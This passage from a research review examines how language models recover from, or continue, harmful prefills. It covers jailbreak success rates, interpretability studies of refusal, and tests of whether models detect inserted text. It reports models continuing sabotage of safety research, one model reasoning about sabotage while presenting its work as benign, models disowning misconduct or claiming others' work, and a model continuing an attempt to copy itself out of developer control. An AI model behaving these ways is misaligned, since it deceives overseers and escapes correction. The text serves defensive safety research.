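Other evidence also suggests that the exception is partly real. The study tested a version of Qwen3-Next Thinking that other developers had altered to remove its refusals. Without any prefill, this version gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests in five attempts, under the same two-judge rule. The scoring can therefore detect harmful answers from this model on most requests, but the original model's rate was only 32.4%. When GPT-5.2 compared pairs of harmful answers for clarity, completeness and depth,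 it preferred the altered model's answer to the prefilled original's in 92.2% of cases. So even when a prefill worked, the answer was usually worse than the model could have written.

The result also applies only to prefills that can be used on any model. When the researchers wrote a prefill specifically for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the model's five-attempt rate rose to 54.8%.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was more robust still when the prefill was in its reasoning trace. Struppek and colleagues read the responses by hand and found that the model typically explained briefly why it could not allow the request, then refused in its final answer. In these cases it clearly recovered, and did so before writing anything harmful. The five-attempt rate is 19.6% according to the grading judge alone, close to the two-judge figure. It is 64.2% according to the other judge, but that judge's rate is 46.4% even without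 a prefill, so it seems to mislabel many of this model's refusals.

The same model almost never recovered in 115 attempts when the prefill was in its final answer and it could not reason first. A prefill tailored to the model succeeded on 92.2% of requests. Its recovery apparently depended on reasoning about the request in its usual way, which an attacker who controls the text can prevent.

### Refusals that come too late to count

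Struppek and colleagues report that successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 and the Qwen3 reasoning models produced harmful content almost entirely in the reasoning trace, and that the models often refused once the trace ended. They still counted these responses as successful attacks. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its trace, and the harmful text was usually well organised, often as numbered steps or working code.

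That is a sensible way to measure danger, but such a response is also a delayed refusal, which this report counts as recovery. The study reports that this happened "often" but gives no number, so any estimate of recovery for these models has to allow for the possibility that they turn back in a large share of the responses the table counts as failures. Some of those responses would be harmless for a user who sees only the final answer, as on many hosted services.

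### What one success in 115 attempts means

If a model recovers from a harmful prefill 96% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that it recovers in all 115 is

0.96^115 ≈ 0.009

so it still fails at least once in about 99% of such series. The 115-attempt measure therefore hardly distinguishes it from a model that never recovers.

In practice the attempts aren't independent in this way, because some requests are easier than others. Without prefills, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct gave a harmful answer at least once in 115 attempts for 67.0% of requests, which would correspond to a success rate of about 1% per attempt if all requests were equally difficult. Five attempts should then succeed on about 5% of requests, and the best of the 23 groups of five might reach perhaps 8% or 10% by luck, but it reached 23.5%. The harmful answers must have been concentrated on certain requests,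 while the model refused others almost every time.

Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 100% with prefills, meaning that at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded on each of the 179 requests. For someone who owns the hardware and can retry at almost no cost, this is the relevant measure.

The success rate for a single attempt would best show how often models recover. The study's detailed results list each model by dataset and judge, but they report only how often at least one of five or 115 attempts succeeded. The five-attempt figures still limit what the single-attempt rate can be. A request counted as a success had between one and five successful attempts, so the average single-attempt rate must lie between one fifth of the five-attempt rate and the full five-attempt rate.

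| Model | Five-attempt rate | Possible range for a single attempt | Estimate if requests and attempts were all alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 91.6% | 18% to 92% | 39% |
| GLM-4.7 | 73.7% | 15% to 74% | 23% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32.4% | 6% to 32% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prefill in the reasoning trace | 17.3% | 3% to 17% | 4% |

For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the range of possible single-attempt success rates is too wide to say whether a typical attempt succeeds. For Qwen3-Next Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, at least 68% and 83% of single attempts failed, respectively, even with the kind of prefill that worked best against each model. Across six recent models, the most effective kind of prefill succeeded at least once in five attempts on an average of 73.7% of requests. An opening that only agreed to help in general terms did so on 19.6%, so at least four out of five single attempts with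 it must have failed.

Some of the failed attacks will be hollow compliance or incoherent text rather than recovery, and some of the attacks counted as successes are delayed refusals. The published figures don't show which group is larger. They do rule out the simplest reading of the headline, that open-weight models given a harmful opening nearly always continue it into a harmful answer.

### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

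Struppek and colleagues left the effect of a prefill's length to later work. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues had already tested much longer prefills in *Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025). They mainly evaluated a defence that checks for harm during generation, but they also measured how models behave without it.

This test requires long harmful answers, which well-aligned models rarely write. Zhang and colleagues obtained them by fine-tuning one of OpenAI's GPT models until it answered every harmful request in four benchmarks, at an average length of more than 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled the tested model's response with the first d tokens of each answer, where d ranged from a few dozen to 2,500, and let the model continue. A response counted as a refusal if any of a set of refusal phrases appeared in the first 50 tokens after the prefill.

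Without a prefill, untreated models refused nearly every request on the AdvBench benchmark. With 25 prefilled tokens, the refusal rate dropped below 10%, including for gpt-oss, and it fell to almost zero as the prefills grew longer. At 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9b-it refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests and no more than 1.3% on any of the other three benchmarks.

Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model that Anthropic released in 2025, did better with short prefills. But after 100 prefilled tokens it refused fewer than 25% of the AdvBench requests, and at greater depths its refusal rate fell to about 0–15% across the four benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a deeply aligned model, presumably because of how it behaved, since its training data are not public. Open models that other researchers had trained on recovery examples also kept refusing for longer, then refused less often as the prefill grew.

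The gpt-oss result seems to conflict with the robustness that Struppek and colleagues found, probably because the prefill was placed differently. The opening markers that Zhang and colleagues list for gpt-oss lead straight into the final answer, which suggests that the model could not reason before it continued. In the FAR.AI study, gpt-oss was also highly vulnerable in that condition. A recovery rate for a reasoning model therefore means little unless the position of the prefill is also reported.

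The longest prefills are less relevant to practical misuse than the short ones, because someone who can supply 2,500 tokens of harmful instructions already has most of what the model would have provided. They are useful for testing whether the model can respond to harm wherever it appears. That ability matters in other attacks, where a disguised request may lead the model itself to write a long harmful answer, and recovery at token 500 could still prevent the rest. In this test, the untreated models showed almost no such ability within their next 50 tokens.

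### What a 50-token window misses

Fifty tokens is two or three sentences, so the window can miss a model that recovers slowly. Suppose that after a harmful prefill a model has a 0.2% chance of turning to refusal at each token. It refuses within 50 tokens in about 10% of responses, within 500 tokens in about 63%, and within 2,000 tokens in about 98%. In a 50-token test, this model would appear to almost always continue, even though it would nearly always recover if allowed to finish, usually after writing hundreds of harmful tokens.

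There is no evidence that the untreated models behave like this. Zhang and colleagues print two examples in which Claude Sonnet 4 continued from a prefill, for 941 tokens in one and more than 4,096 in the other. Because the two examples were chosen as illustrations, they can't be used to estimate how common late refusal is, but they show that a longer window would not have led to refusal in every response.

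Phrase matching can miss a recovery that uses none of the listed phrases. For example, a model asked about self-harm might break off and urge the user to call a crisis line, which is a better response than a bare refusal but contains no "I cannot". A reasoning model may decide in its trace to decline, in words quite unlike those it uses with a user. Phrase matching can also count a harmful answer as a refusal because it happens to contain a listed phrase, for instance in a line of dialogue. With refusal rates close to zero, this second error can't have been frequent, so the measured rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

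An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose a model meets a harmful prefill and behaves as follows:

- in 25% of attempts it refuses at once;
- in 25% it refuses after several hundred tokens of harmful text;
- in 20% it complies hollowly;
- in 30% it gives a full harmful answer.

The model's recovery rate is 50%. Searching for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens would give a refusal rate of 25%. If a judge counts any useful harmful text as a success, whatever follows it, 55% of single attempts would succeed. The success rate would rise to 98% if only one of five independent attempts has to succeed, and to practically 100% with 115 attempts. Depending on the measure, researchers could correctly report that the model recovers half the time or that attacks on it practically always succeed.

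### Continuation tests on newer frontier models

Neither of these studies covers the most capable hosted models of 2026. Since the newest Claude models do not accept prefills, evidence about them has to come from Anthropic or from testers who work with the company. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, is one such tester, and its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and for pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

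In this test, the model acts as a research agent inside an AI company and is partway through safety research. Nobody asks it for anything harmful, but its earlier reasoning and actions, which another model wrote, show the beginnings of an attempt to sabotage the work. The testers cut this history off at various points and let the model under test take over. They check whether it points out and corrects the earlier problems or actively continues the sabotage.

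Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models when they started the same kind of work without such a history. The inserted history therefore influenced three of the models, but in the great majority of cases it didn't make them continue.

These rates look far better than those for open-weight models, partly because UK AISI averages over inputs instead of checking whether at least one of many attempts succeeds.

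The rates also don't show how often the models recovered, because a model that does not actively continue the sabotage may still fail to mention it. A test that read only the output could also mistake some continuations for recoveries. In 65% of the cases where the history contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, the model reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as benign. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

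A LessWrong post, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, describes the same two findings in Anthropic's system card. Mythos Preview continued such trajectories more often than earlier models, and when it did, its reasoning became a less faithful account of its actions. UK AISI ran its tests in collaboration with Anthropic, so the system card may describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

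The models may also have behaved better because they recognised a test. When UK AISI asked them directly, all four could reliably tell its scenarios from real use, so the institute advises caution about the results. The zero for Opus 4.7 needs particular caution, because a model with a true continuation rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of showing no continuations in 300 trials.

Claude Sonnet 4's collapse after 100 prefilled tokens and Opus 4.7's perfect score don't show that Claude models have learned to recover, because the two tests differ in almost everything that affects the result. Sonnet 4 continued a direct answer to a harmful request, and a short search for refusal phrases decided the outcome. Opus 4.7 took over a long research task with a legitimate purpose, and graders looked at what it did next. A model might be good at correcting sabotage in work it takes over and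 still continue a recipe for a weapon, or the reverse. The preference questions that Wang and colleagues put to Claude Opus 4.5 don't show whether it recovers from harmful text either, since they contain nothing harmful. None of these tests covers a hosted model from OpenAI or Google. The closest evidence for OpenAI's hosted models comes from the open-weight gpt-oss, whose recovery depended heavily on whether it could reason first.

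## What happens inside a model that continues harmful text

An aligned model may refuse a request when it writes the whole reply but answer the same request after a harmful prefill. There are two possible reasons. Under *passive continuation*, the model's general tendency to extend the text already in its turn (autoregressive consistency) outweighs refusal. Under *active suppression*, the prefill activates some part of the network that turns refusal off. To teach recovery, developers might fix active suppression by disabling the part responsible, but against passive continuation they would have to strengthen refusal at later positions in the reply.

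The most direct evidence comes from a July 2026 preprint by Kwon, an independent researcher, who experimented mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small aligned model from Alibaba. The results favour the explanation that the model passively continues the harmful text. But the preprint is one person's work, most of the effects it reports are partial, and it leaves a small safety-specific effect unexplained.

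### The harm reading at the end of the request

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revises that state over a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which weights the earlier tokens differently. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's state into probabilities for the next token.

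A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state h as input. To detect harmful requests, it computes

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on the hidden states of requests they have already labeled. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the state in a simple form. It doesn't show that the model uses it.

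Kwon trained a probe to detect harmful requests from the model's internal state at the last token before the reply. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the probe scored the harmful one higher 99.6% of the time. A short prefill that agreed to help cut the model's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The probe still gave the harmful requests that the model answered an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

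A prefill comes too late to change the model's state at the end of the request, so the score would be the same whatever text followed, as Kwon acknowledges. The score therefore doesn't show that recognition of harm survives the attack, but it does rule out the explanation that the model answers because it never registered the request as harmful. The same held for three other models of up to 3.8 billion parameters, and for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, where the prefill cut refusal from 100% to 15%.

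It is less certain how well the probe measures harm in general. Kwon trained it on AdvBench. Its average score fell to 0.49 on harmful requests from XSTest, which are worded differently. Harmless XSTest requests that only sound harmful scored 0.21, so the probe responds to more than alarming words, but its score also depends on phrasing.

With a weaker prefill that acknowledged the request without promising anything, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. It was somewhat more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores. When a refused request was paired with an answered one, the refused request had the higher score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that the harm reading affects whether the model refuses, but that a strong prefill outweighs it. With only 70 requests, differences in topic or tone could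 explain part of this pattern.

### Restoring refusal by changing hidden states

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state causes a behaviour. The researcher changes the state partway through the computation and compares the output with that of an unchanged run.

In Kwon's most striking result of this kind, replacing the state where the continuation begins with the average state from harmful requests brought refusal back to about 100%. The average from harmless requests worked just as well, so the effect had nothing to do with harm. Both averages came from the end of the prompt, where the model is about to begin a reply. The change may have made the model start a new reply, much as some defences try to do by re-inserting the header tokens that open a turn.

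A narrower change, adding the harm direction to the hidden states in the response, raised refusal to 48%, while the control, adding random directions of the same size, gave 14% on average. The harm direction is the direction in which hidden states differ between harmful and harmless requests. When Kwon found the direction on one set of requests and tested it on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. So the harm signal can cause refusal during a harmful continuation, though the model still refused less than half the time.

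Kwon then varied where in the response to add it:

| Where the harm direction was added | Refusal |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Whole response | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |

Kwon concludes that the prefill takes effect in an early window. The response was only 22 tokens long, four prefilled and 18 generated, so its first half was the prefill plus about seven new tokens. A change that starts halfway also leaves only about ten tokens in which a refusal phrase could appear.

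When Kwon added the direction only to the generated tokens, not the prefilled ones, refusal stayed at 3% or below, even early in the response. The weak result in the second half may therefore be more because that half contains no prefilled tokens than because it comes late. Adding the direction seems to work by altering the states of the prefilled tokens and continuing to do so over the next few tokens. The effect also depends on the prefill's wording. Refusal returned in 86% of cases after a very short opening, but in only 6% to 12% after a longer one that committed the model to a detailed answer.

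Shifting the model's hidden states toward those it has when refusing worked better. Kwon averaged the hidden states from early in the response, separately for when the model refused without a prefill and when it complied after one. Adding the difference between the two averages to the early part of prefilled responses raised refusal from about 0% to 74% on 100 new requests. Adding it throughout the response gave 78%, and a random change of the same size gave 0%. Refusal of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. In Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, the same procedure restored refusal in 69% of cases.

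This shows that the early state is enough to determine whether the model refuses, but not what normally produces that state. One average comes from a model writing a refusal and the other from a model writing an answer, so their difference includes everything that goes with writing refusal text. Adding that difference may be much like supplying a refusal opening, which Qi and colleagues found was enough to make even base models refuse.

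### Cutting attention to the prefill

Attention knockout removes a connection instead of adding a signal. Each attention head gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. Kwon added ln(1 − λ) to the scores of the prefilled tokens. When λ is 1, the added term is minus infinity, so the prefilled tokens get zero weight and the weights of the other tokens rise to keep the sum at one.

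Kwon applied this to the first few tokens after the prefill. It cannot affect which token comes first, because the model predicts that token from the state of the last prefilled token. The experiment therefore tests whether the model must keep using the prefill to continue the harmful answer, not how the answer starts.

Blocking early attention to the prefill raised refusal from 3% to 24%. When Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt as a control, refusal stayed at about 1% to 3%. The difference was 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 30). Blocking attention only later in the response had almost no effect. Results for Phi-3-mini were nearly the same, with refusal at 25% against 1% for the control.

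Kwon also measured harmful content with an automatic rule that detects procedural instructions. The rate of harmful content fell 33 points, from 51% to 18%, while refusal rose by only 21 points, so recovery doesn't explain the whole drop. The drop is still useful evidence because it doesn't depend on matching refusal phrases.

### The base-model control

Both active suppression and passive continuation could explain a rise in refusal after the knockout. If the prefill actively suppresses refusal, cutting the connection to it would release that refusal. If the model is passively continuing the text, it may default to refusing once it is cut off from the harmful answer. To distinguish between the two accounts, Kwon repeated the knockout on base models, which have almost no refusal for a prefill to suppress.

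The table gives the share of replies with harmful content.

| Model | No knockout | Early attention to prefill blocked | Equal attention elsewhere blocked | Late attention to prefill blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, aligned | 51% | 18% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, aligned | 16% | 0% | 23% | 4% |

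In the 1.5B base model, blocking early attention to the prefill cut harmful content by 39 points, slightly more than the 33 points in the aligned version. If the prefill worked mainly by suppressing safety, blocking attention to it should have had a much larger effect in the aligned model. Both models apparently need to keep attending to the prefill to continue it, as they presumably would with any text.

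The control doesn't fully rule out active suppression, because the same connections could carry ordinary continuation in both models and some additional suppression in the aligned one. Kwon looked for this by tracking where probability went when the knockout made compliance less likely. In the aligned 1.5B model, about 24% of the probability lost by the compliant next token went to tokens that begin a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. Safety training has therefore added a small pull towards refusal. Kwon's measurements can't show whether this pull comes from a suppressed mechanism becoming active again or whether refusal is just the aligned model's usual second most likely response.

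Kwon also tested whether this pull runs through the early MLPs by giving them the inputs they would have received with the prefill blocked, while leaving everything else unchanged. The compliant token's probability fell by 21 percentage points in the aligned model and 25 in the base model, but the probability of refusal rose by only about a quarter of a point. The MLPs help sustain the continuation in both models but don't seem to carry the extra pull. But the test scored a fixed text one token at a time, so it could miss a refusal that takes several tokens to build up.

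The results are least clear for the larger aligned model, Qwen2.5-7B, which still refused 24% of the time under the prefill. Blocking early attention eliminated harmful content but did not increase recovery, with refusal at 20%. Blocking only late attention also cut harmful content, from 16% to 4%. This doesn't fit the early window well, although rates this low make it hard to measure a difference. The base model's results still support the passive account at 7 billion parameters, but the finding that a released model falls back on refusal comes from two models with under 4 billion.

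### Whether refusal has a single switch

If one component or one feature of the hidden state controlled refusal, a prefill would have an obvious target. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found something close to this in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for harmful and for harmless requests, at the template tokens between the request and the reply, and took the difference. After scaling it to length one, to give r, they removed it from every hidden state h:

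h′ = h − (r · h) r

The models then answered many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and their scores on most tests of general ability changed little. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous.

Kwon looked for a direction that separates refusal from compliance when every request is harmful, using the 70 requests with the weaker prefill. The best single direction ranked a refused case above an answered one 73% of the time, and a probe that used the whole state did so about 85% of the time. Adding a direction of this kind under the full prefill restored almost no refusal. With no prefill, zeroing any one of the model's 336 attention heads left refusal at 100%. Kwon concludes that the decision is spread over many directions and components, but in SmolLM2, the only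 other model family that gave a usable comparison, the full probe did no better than the best single direction.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless requests, so their direction may represent harm or danger rather than the decision to refuse, as they acknowledge. Removing it could disable refusal by taking away an input that a distributed process needs. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who also found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and jailbreaks that affected only refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, but adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

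Some attacks do weaken the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues appended an optimised string of characters to harmful requests for Qwen 1.8B Chat. The attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the string, and the direction's strength fell to about the level seen with harmless requests. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a similar drop for other jailbreak prompts in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. A prefill can't weaken the direction at the end of the prompt, because the model's state there is fixed before the prefill begins. Active suppression could therefore describe some jailbreaks well but prefilling poorly.

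### Competing heads and larger models

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack closely related to prefilling, which puts text that invites a continuation just after the user's turn instead of inside it. Using a form of activation patching on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found a few attention heads that strongly influenced the outcome. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it made harmful answers more common, and a continuation head if zeroing it made them less common.

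In Llama, with one reply per AdvBench request, the attack succeeded 16.0% of the time. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut this to 4.4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. This resembles two competing tendencies more than a switch. Kwon may have found no head that mattered because that test used requests without a prefill, which the model readily refuses, and small changes are easier to detect when the two tendencies are nearly balanced. The labels "safety" and "continuation" describe only each head's effect on the success rate. A continuation head might promote continuing any text or might specifically counteract safety, and running the same test on base models would help show which.

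Refusal can also compete with another continuation when the response has no harmful opening. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B hazardous questions that it usually refused. When it had to answer with a single letter from a list, it almost never refused. Disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letter cut the correct letter's probability from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised the probability of beginning a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Weakening the competing continuation again made refusal slightly more likely, although the model still overwhelmingly answered.

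The strongest evidence for active suppression comes from reasoning models. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe to estimate, at each token of the reasoning trace, how likely the model was to refuse. In several poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high through most of the trace, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end the trace, just before the final answer. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads. Disabling some of these heads raised the estimate again and brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%, a much larger effect than Kwon's knockout had on refusal.

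That probe may have detected harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse, because Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. The drop might then mean only that the model has moved on to writing an answer. They also found that cutting the trace short made the drop smaller and refusal more common, but passive continuation would explain this equally well, since a shorter trace gives the model less of a plan to follow. They tested direct requests and adversarial prompts, not harmful prefills. Without a base-model control like Kwon's, it is also hard to tell heads that suppress refusal from heads that carry out whatever plan the trace contains.

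*First Token Matters* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that low refusal probabilities show that safety is being suppressed. It tracks how possible opening words rank at each layer of reasoning models as they begin to respond to harmful requests. In the deep layers, agreeable openings outrank refusals even when the model goes on to refuse. This preference seems to reflect how these models start reasoning, regardless of whether they later refuse.

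Refusal may also be harder to isolate in reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) removed a refusal direction from four of them. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30%. Kwon's small models don't write a reasoning trace, so the results may not apply to a model such as gpt-oss-120b, which recovered far more often when it could reason about the request first.

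## Whether recovery requires noticing that the text was inserted

A model could recover from a harmful prefill because it classifies the text as harmful, whoever wrote it. It could also recover because it detects that the text doesn't match what it would have said, whether or not it also infers that someone else wrote it.

If a model can recover just by judging that text is harmful, developers can train it to stop wherever harmful text appears in its turn, including text it wrote itself after a disguised request. If recovery depends on detecting a mismatch between the text and what the model would normally write, an attacker could weaken it by imitating the model's style, and there would be little mismatch to detect in harmful text the model wrote itself.

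Harmful prefills can't distinguish between these explanations. The text is both harmful and out of character for an aligned model, so both explanations predict refusal. Asking the model afterwards who wrote the text doesn't help much, since safety training could also lead it to deny writing harmful text. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using harmless preference questions.

### Inserting the wrong preference

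Of the 1,527 questions that Wang and colleagues started from, Claude Opus 4.5 had a stable preference on 652. Eight models had enough stable preferences to study. The inserted text went in one of three places:

- in the model's reasoning, which broke off in mid-sentence for the model to continue;
- at the start of its answer, which also broke off;
- in an earlier turn, as a complete answer, after which the user asked for a final choice.

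Claude models don't accept prefills in their hidden reasoning, so for them the inserted reasoning went into a visible block at the top of the reply. The earlier-turn version isn't strictly a prefill, because the model starts a new turn after it.

In the basic version, the tested model had written the inserted text itself when instructed to argue for a given side. Opposite-direction text argued against the model's stable preference. Same-direction text argued for that preference and served as a comparison, since it was also inserted but gave the model nothing to disagree with.

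GPT-5 then judged the final position of each reply, and counted a reply as resistance even if it only hedged away from the inserted position. The tested model had to answer the detection question without reasoning first. It also answered the same question about replies it had written entirely itself, which gave a false-positive rate.

With opposite-direction text, Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged one of its own replies as containing an insertion. It resisted 48.6% of the insertions in its reasoning. It usually changed direction with a word such as "actually", but in 40% of the replies that resisted, it wrote its normal answer without acknowledging the text before it.

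The detection rates depend heavily on how the model is asked. With the strongest prompting, which let the model reason before it answered, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. A plainer question that didn't mention prefill attacks lowered its accuracy in every condition. The 9% to 35% range is therefore a low estimate of what Opus 4.5 can detect when asked.

A model that can detect a replaced turn when asked may still not mention it unprompted. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations. When asked to rate how suspicious turns were, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when 14 models, including Opus 4.6, simply continued the conversations, each mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of replies.

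### Resistance without detection

Each reply falls into one of four combinations, since a model can detect the insertion or not, and resist it or not. For insertions in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 did both in about 24% of trials and neither in about 40%. In 25% it resisted but then said that all the text was its own, and in 11% it detected the insertion but had gone along with it. The mismatched combinations varied with the place of insertion:

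| Place of insertion | Detected | Detected but complied | Resisted but did not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Detection is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance, at least as this test measures it. At the start of the answer, the position most like an ordinary harmful prefill, Opus 4.5 went along with most of the insertions it later identified.

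Detection and resistance are somewhat related. When text was inserted in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted in about two thirds of the trials in which it detected the text and in under two fifths of the others. But the model was asked about detection after it had replied, so resistance may have caused some of the detection, since contradicting its own opening gives a model a clue that something is wrong. When Opus 4.5 explained its detections, it cited such a contradiction in 16% of the cases involving reasoning and 50% of those involving an earlier turn.

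Across models, places of insertion and directions, detection accuracy and resistance barely correlated (r = 0.08), so how well a model detects insertions in a given condition barely predicts how often it resists them. However, four of the eight models hardly ever detected anything, which limits how strongly the two measures could correlate. Those four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, still resisted some insertions, so they must have been responding to something other than a belief about authorship that they could report.

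### Style affects detection and content affects resistance

To find out what affects detection and resistance, Wang and colleagues varied the style of the inserted text separately from its position. They had other models reword the text while keeping its argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had almost no consistent effect on resistance.

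By contrast, changing the position from one the model shared to one it rejected raised the odds of resistance in all eight models, by a factor of between 6.5 and 32, but raised the odds of detection by less than a factor of two in the Claude models. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, since a position it rejected multiplied its odds of detection by 3.7, while a foreign style did not change them.

Two further tests fit this pattern. When the writer of the inserted text had five examples of Opus 4.5's natural replies to imitate, detection fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero in the other two places. Resistance also fell, but by less. When the team added back questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent, resistance was much higher for more consistent preferences, while detection hardly changed. An attacker who copied a model's style could therefore remove most of its ability to detect a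 prefill while leaving much of its resistance intact.

Even when a model detects inserted text, it may be responding to something odd in the text rather than distinguishing it from its own writing. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning traces of four open-weight models and warned the models that the traces might have been changed. The models detected the edits only modestly better than chance, and did about as well on traces that other models had written. They could often locate an irrelevant step but almost never a paraphrased or missing one.

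Making a model suspicious of its own text can still help it resist. When a system prompt warned Opus 4.5 that some of its text might be inserted, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points and its detection by 24 to 28. But the prompt also included an instruction to refuse to be steered by text that wasn't its own, so some of the added resistance may come from following that instruction. The warning also made Opus 4.5 more likely to reverse its position when its earlier turns were untouched, raising the rate from 1% to 12%.

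### Disowning a record of misconduct

In the study's misalignment-continuation tests, Wang and colleagues took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying out model weights. They cut each transcript off in its last quarter and had the tested model continue it. When asked afterwards whether it had written the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 said it had not in 88% of cases, the study's highest detection figure for text with harmful content.

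That figure has no control, because the team couldn't readily produce transcripts in which Opus 4.5 itself behaves just as badly. Without them, nobody knows how often the model would disown its own misconduct. The concern is real, because when Opus 4.6 was asked about ordinary coding work, it disowned nearly all of it, including most of its own successful solutions.

The coding tests also showed the opposite bias, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. When Gemini was shown a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that passed its tests, it claimed to remember the whole thinking process. If models take credit for good work regardless of who did it, they may also disclaim bad behaviour, including their own.

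Formatting can also reveal an insertion. When the testing software reloaded saved transcripts, it added tags to GPT-5.2's messages. The software's transcript viewer didn't show the tags, but the tested model received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text. On chat transcripts, its attribution rate, apparently the share it said it hadn't written, was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding transcripts, the rate was slightly lower with the tags, but each condition had only 47 examples.

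How the models behaved next is more relevant to recovery than whom they blamed. A model can evidently stop misbehaving without acknowledging the misconduct. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, yet most models acknowledged it in fewer than 10%. Opus 4.5 acknowledged it most often, in about 48% of cases.

There is some evidence that models are more likely to continue text they believe they wrote. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 generally carried on once it believed it had begun an attempt to copy itself out of its developer's control. Anthropic described this as the model's excessive deference to a past instance of itself. If belief in authorship does have this effect, a model that disowned the text might recover more often, though recovery doesn't require disowning it.

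### Comparing an answer with an earlier plan

These tests measure only behaviour. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) investigated what a model computes when it reports a prefill. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and eight pairs of harmless prompts. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open, such as a request to think of a food, and the other named it, such as a question about haggis.

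An aligned model's topic for an open-ended prompt is often largely determined before it writes a word. Over 50 samples per prompt, Llama's topics varied much less than its base model's. A prefill that begins to describe haggis will therefore usually conflict with the topic the model would have chosen. The researchers told Llama that there was a 50% chance of a prefill, and asked it to answer the question, examine its answer and judge whether it had been prefilled.

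A transformer caches the keys and values it computes for each token, and later tokens draw on this cache through attention. G. and Lindsey replaced the cached entries for the user's prompt with those from the other prompt in the pair, and left the entries for the answer unchanged. The replacement could change the verdict even when they made it after the answer was finished, just as Llama began to examine the answer.

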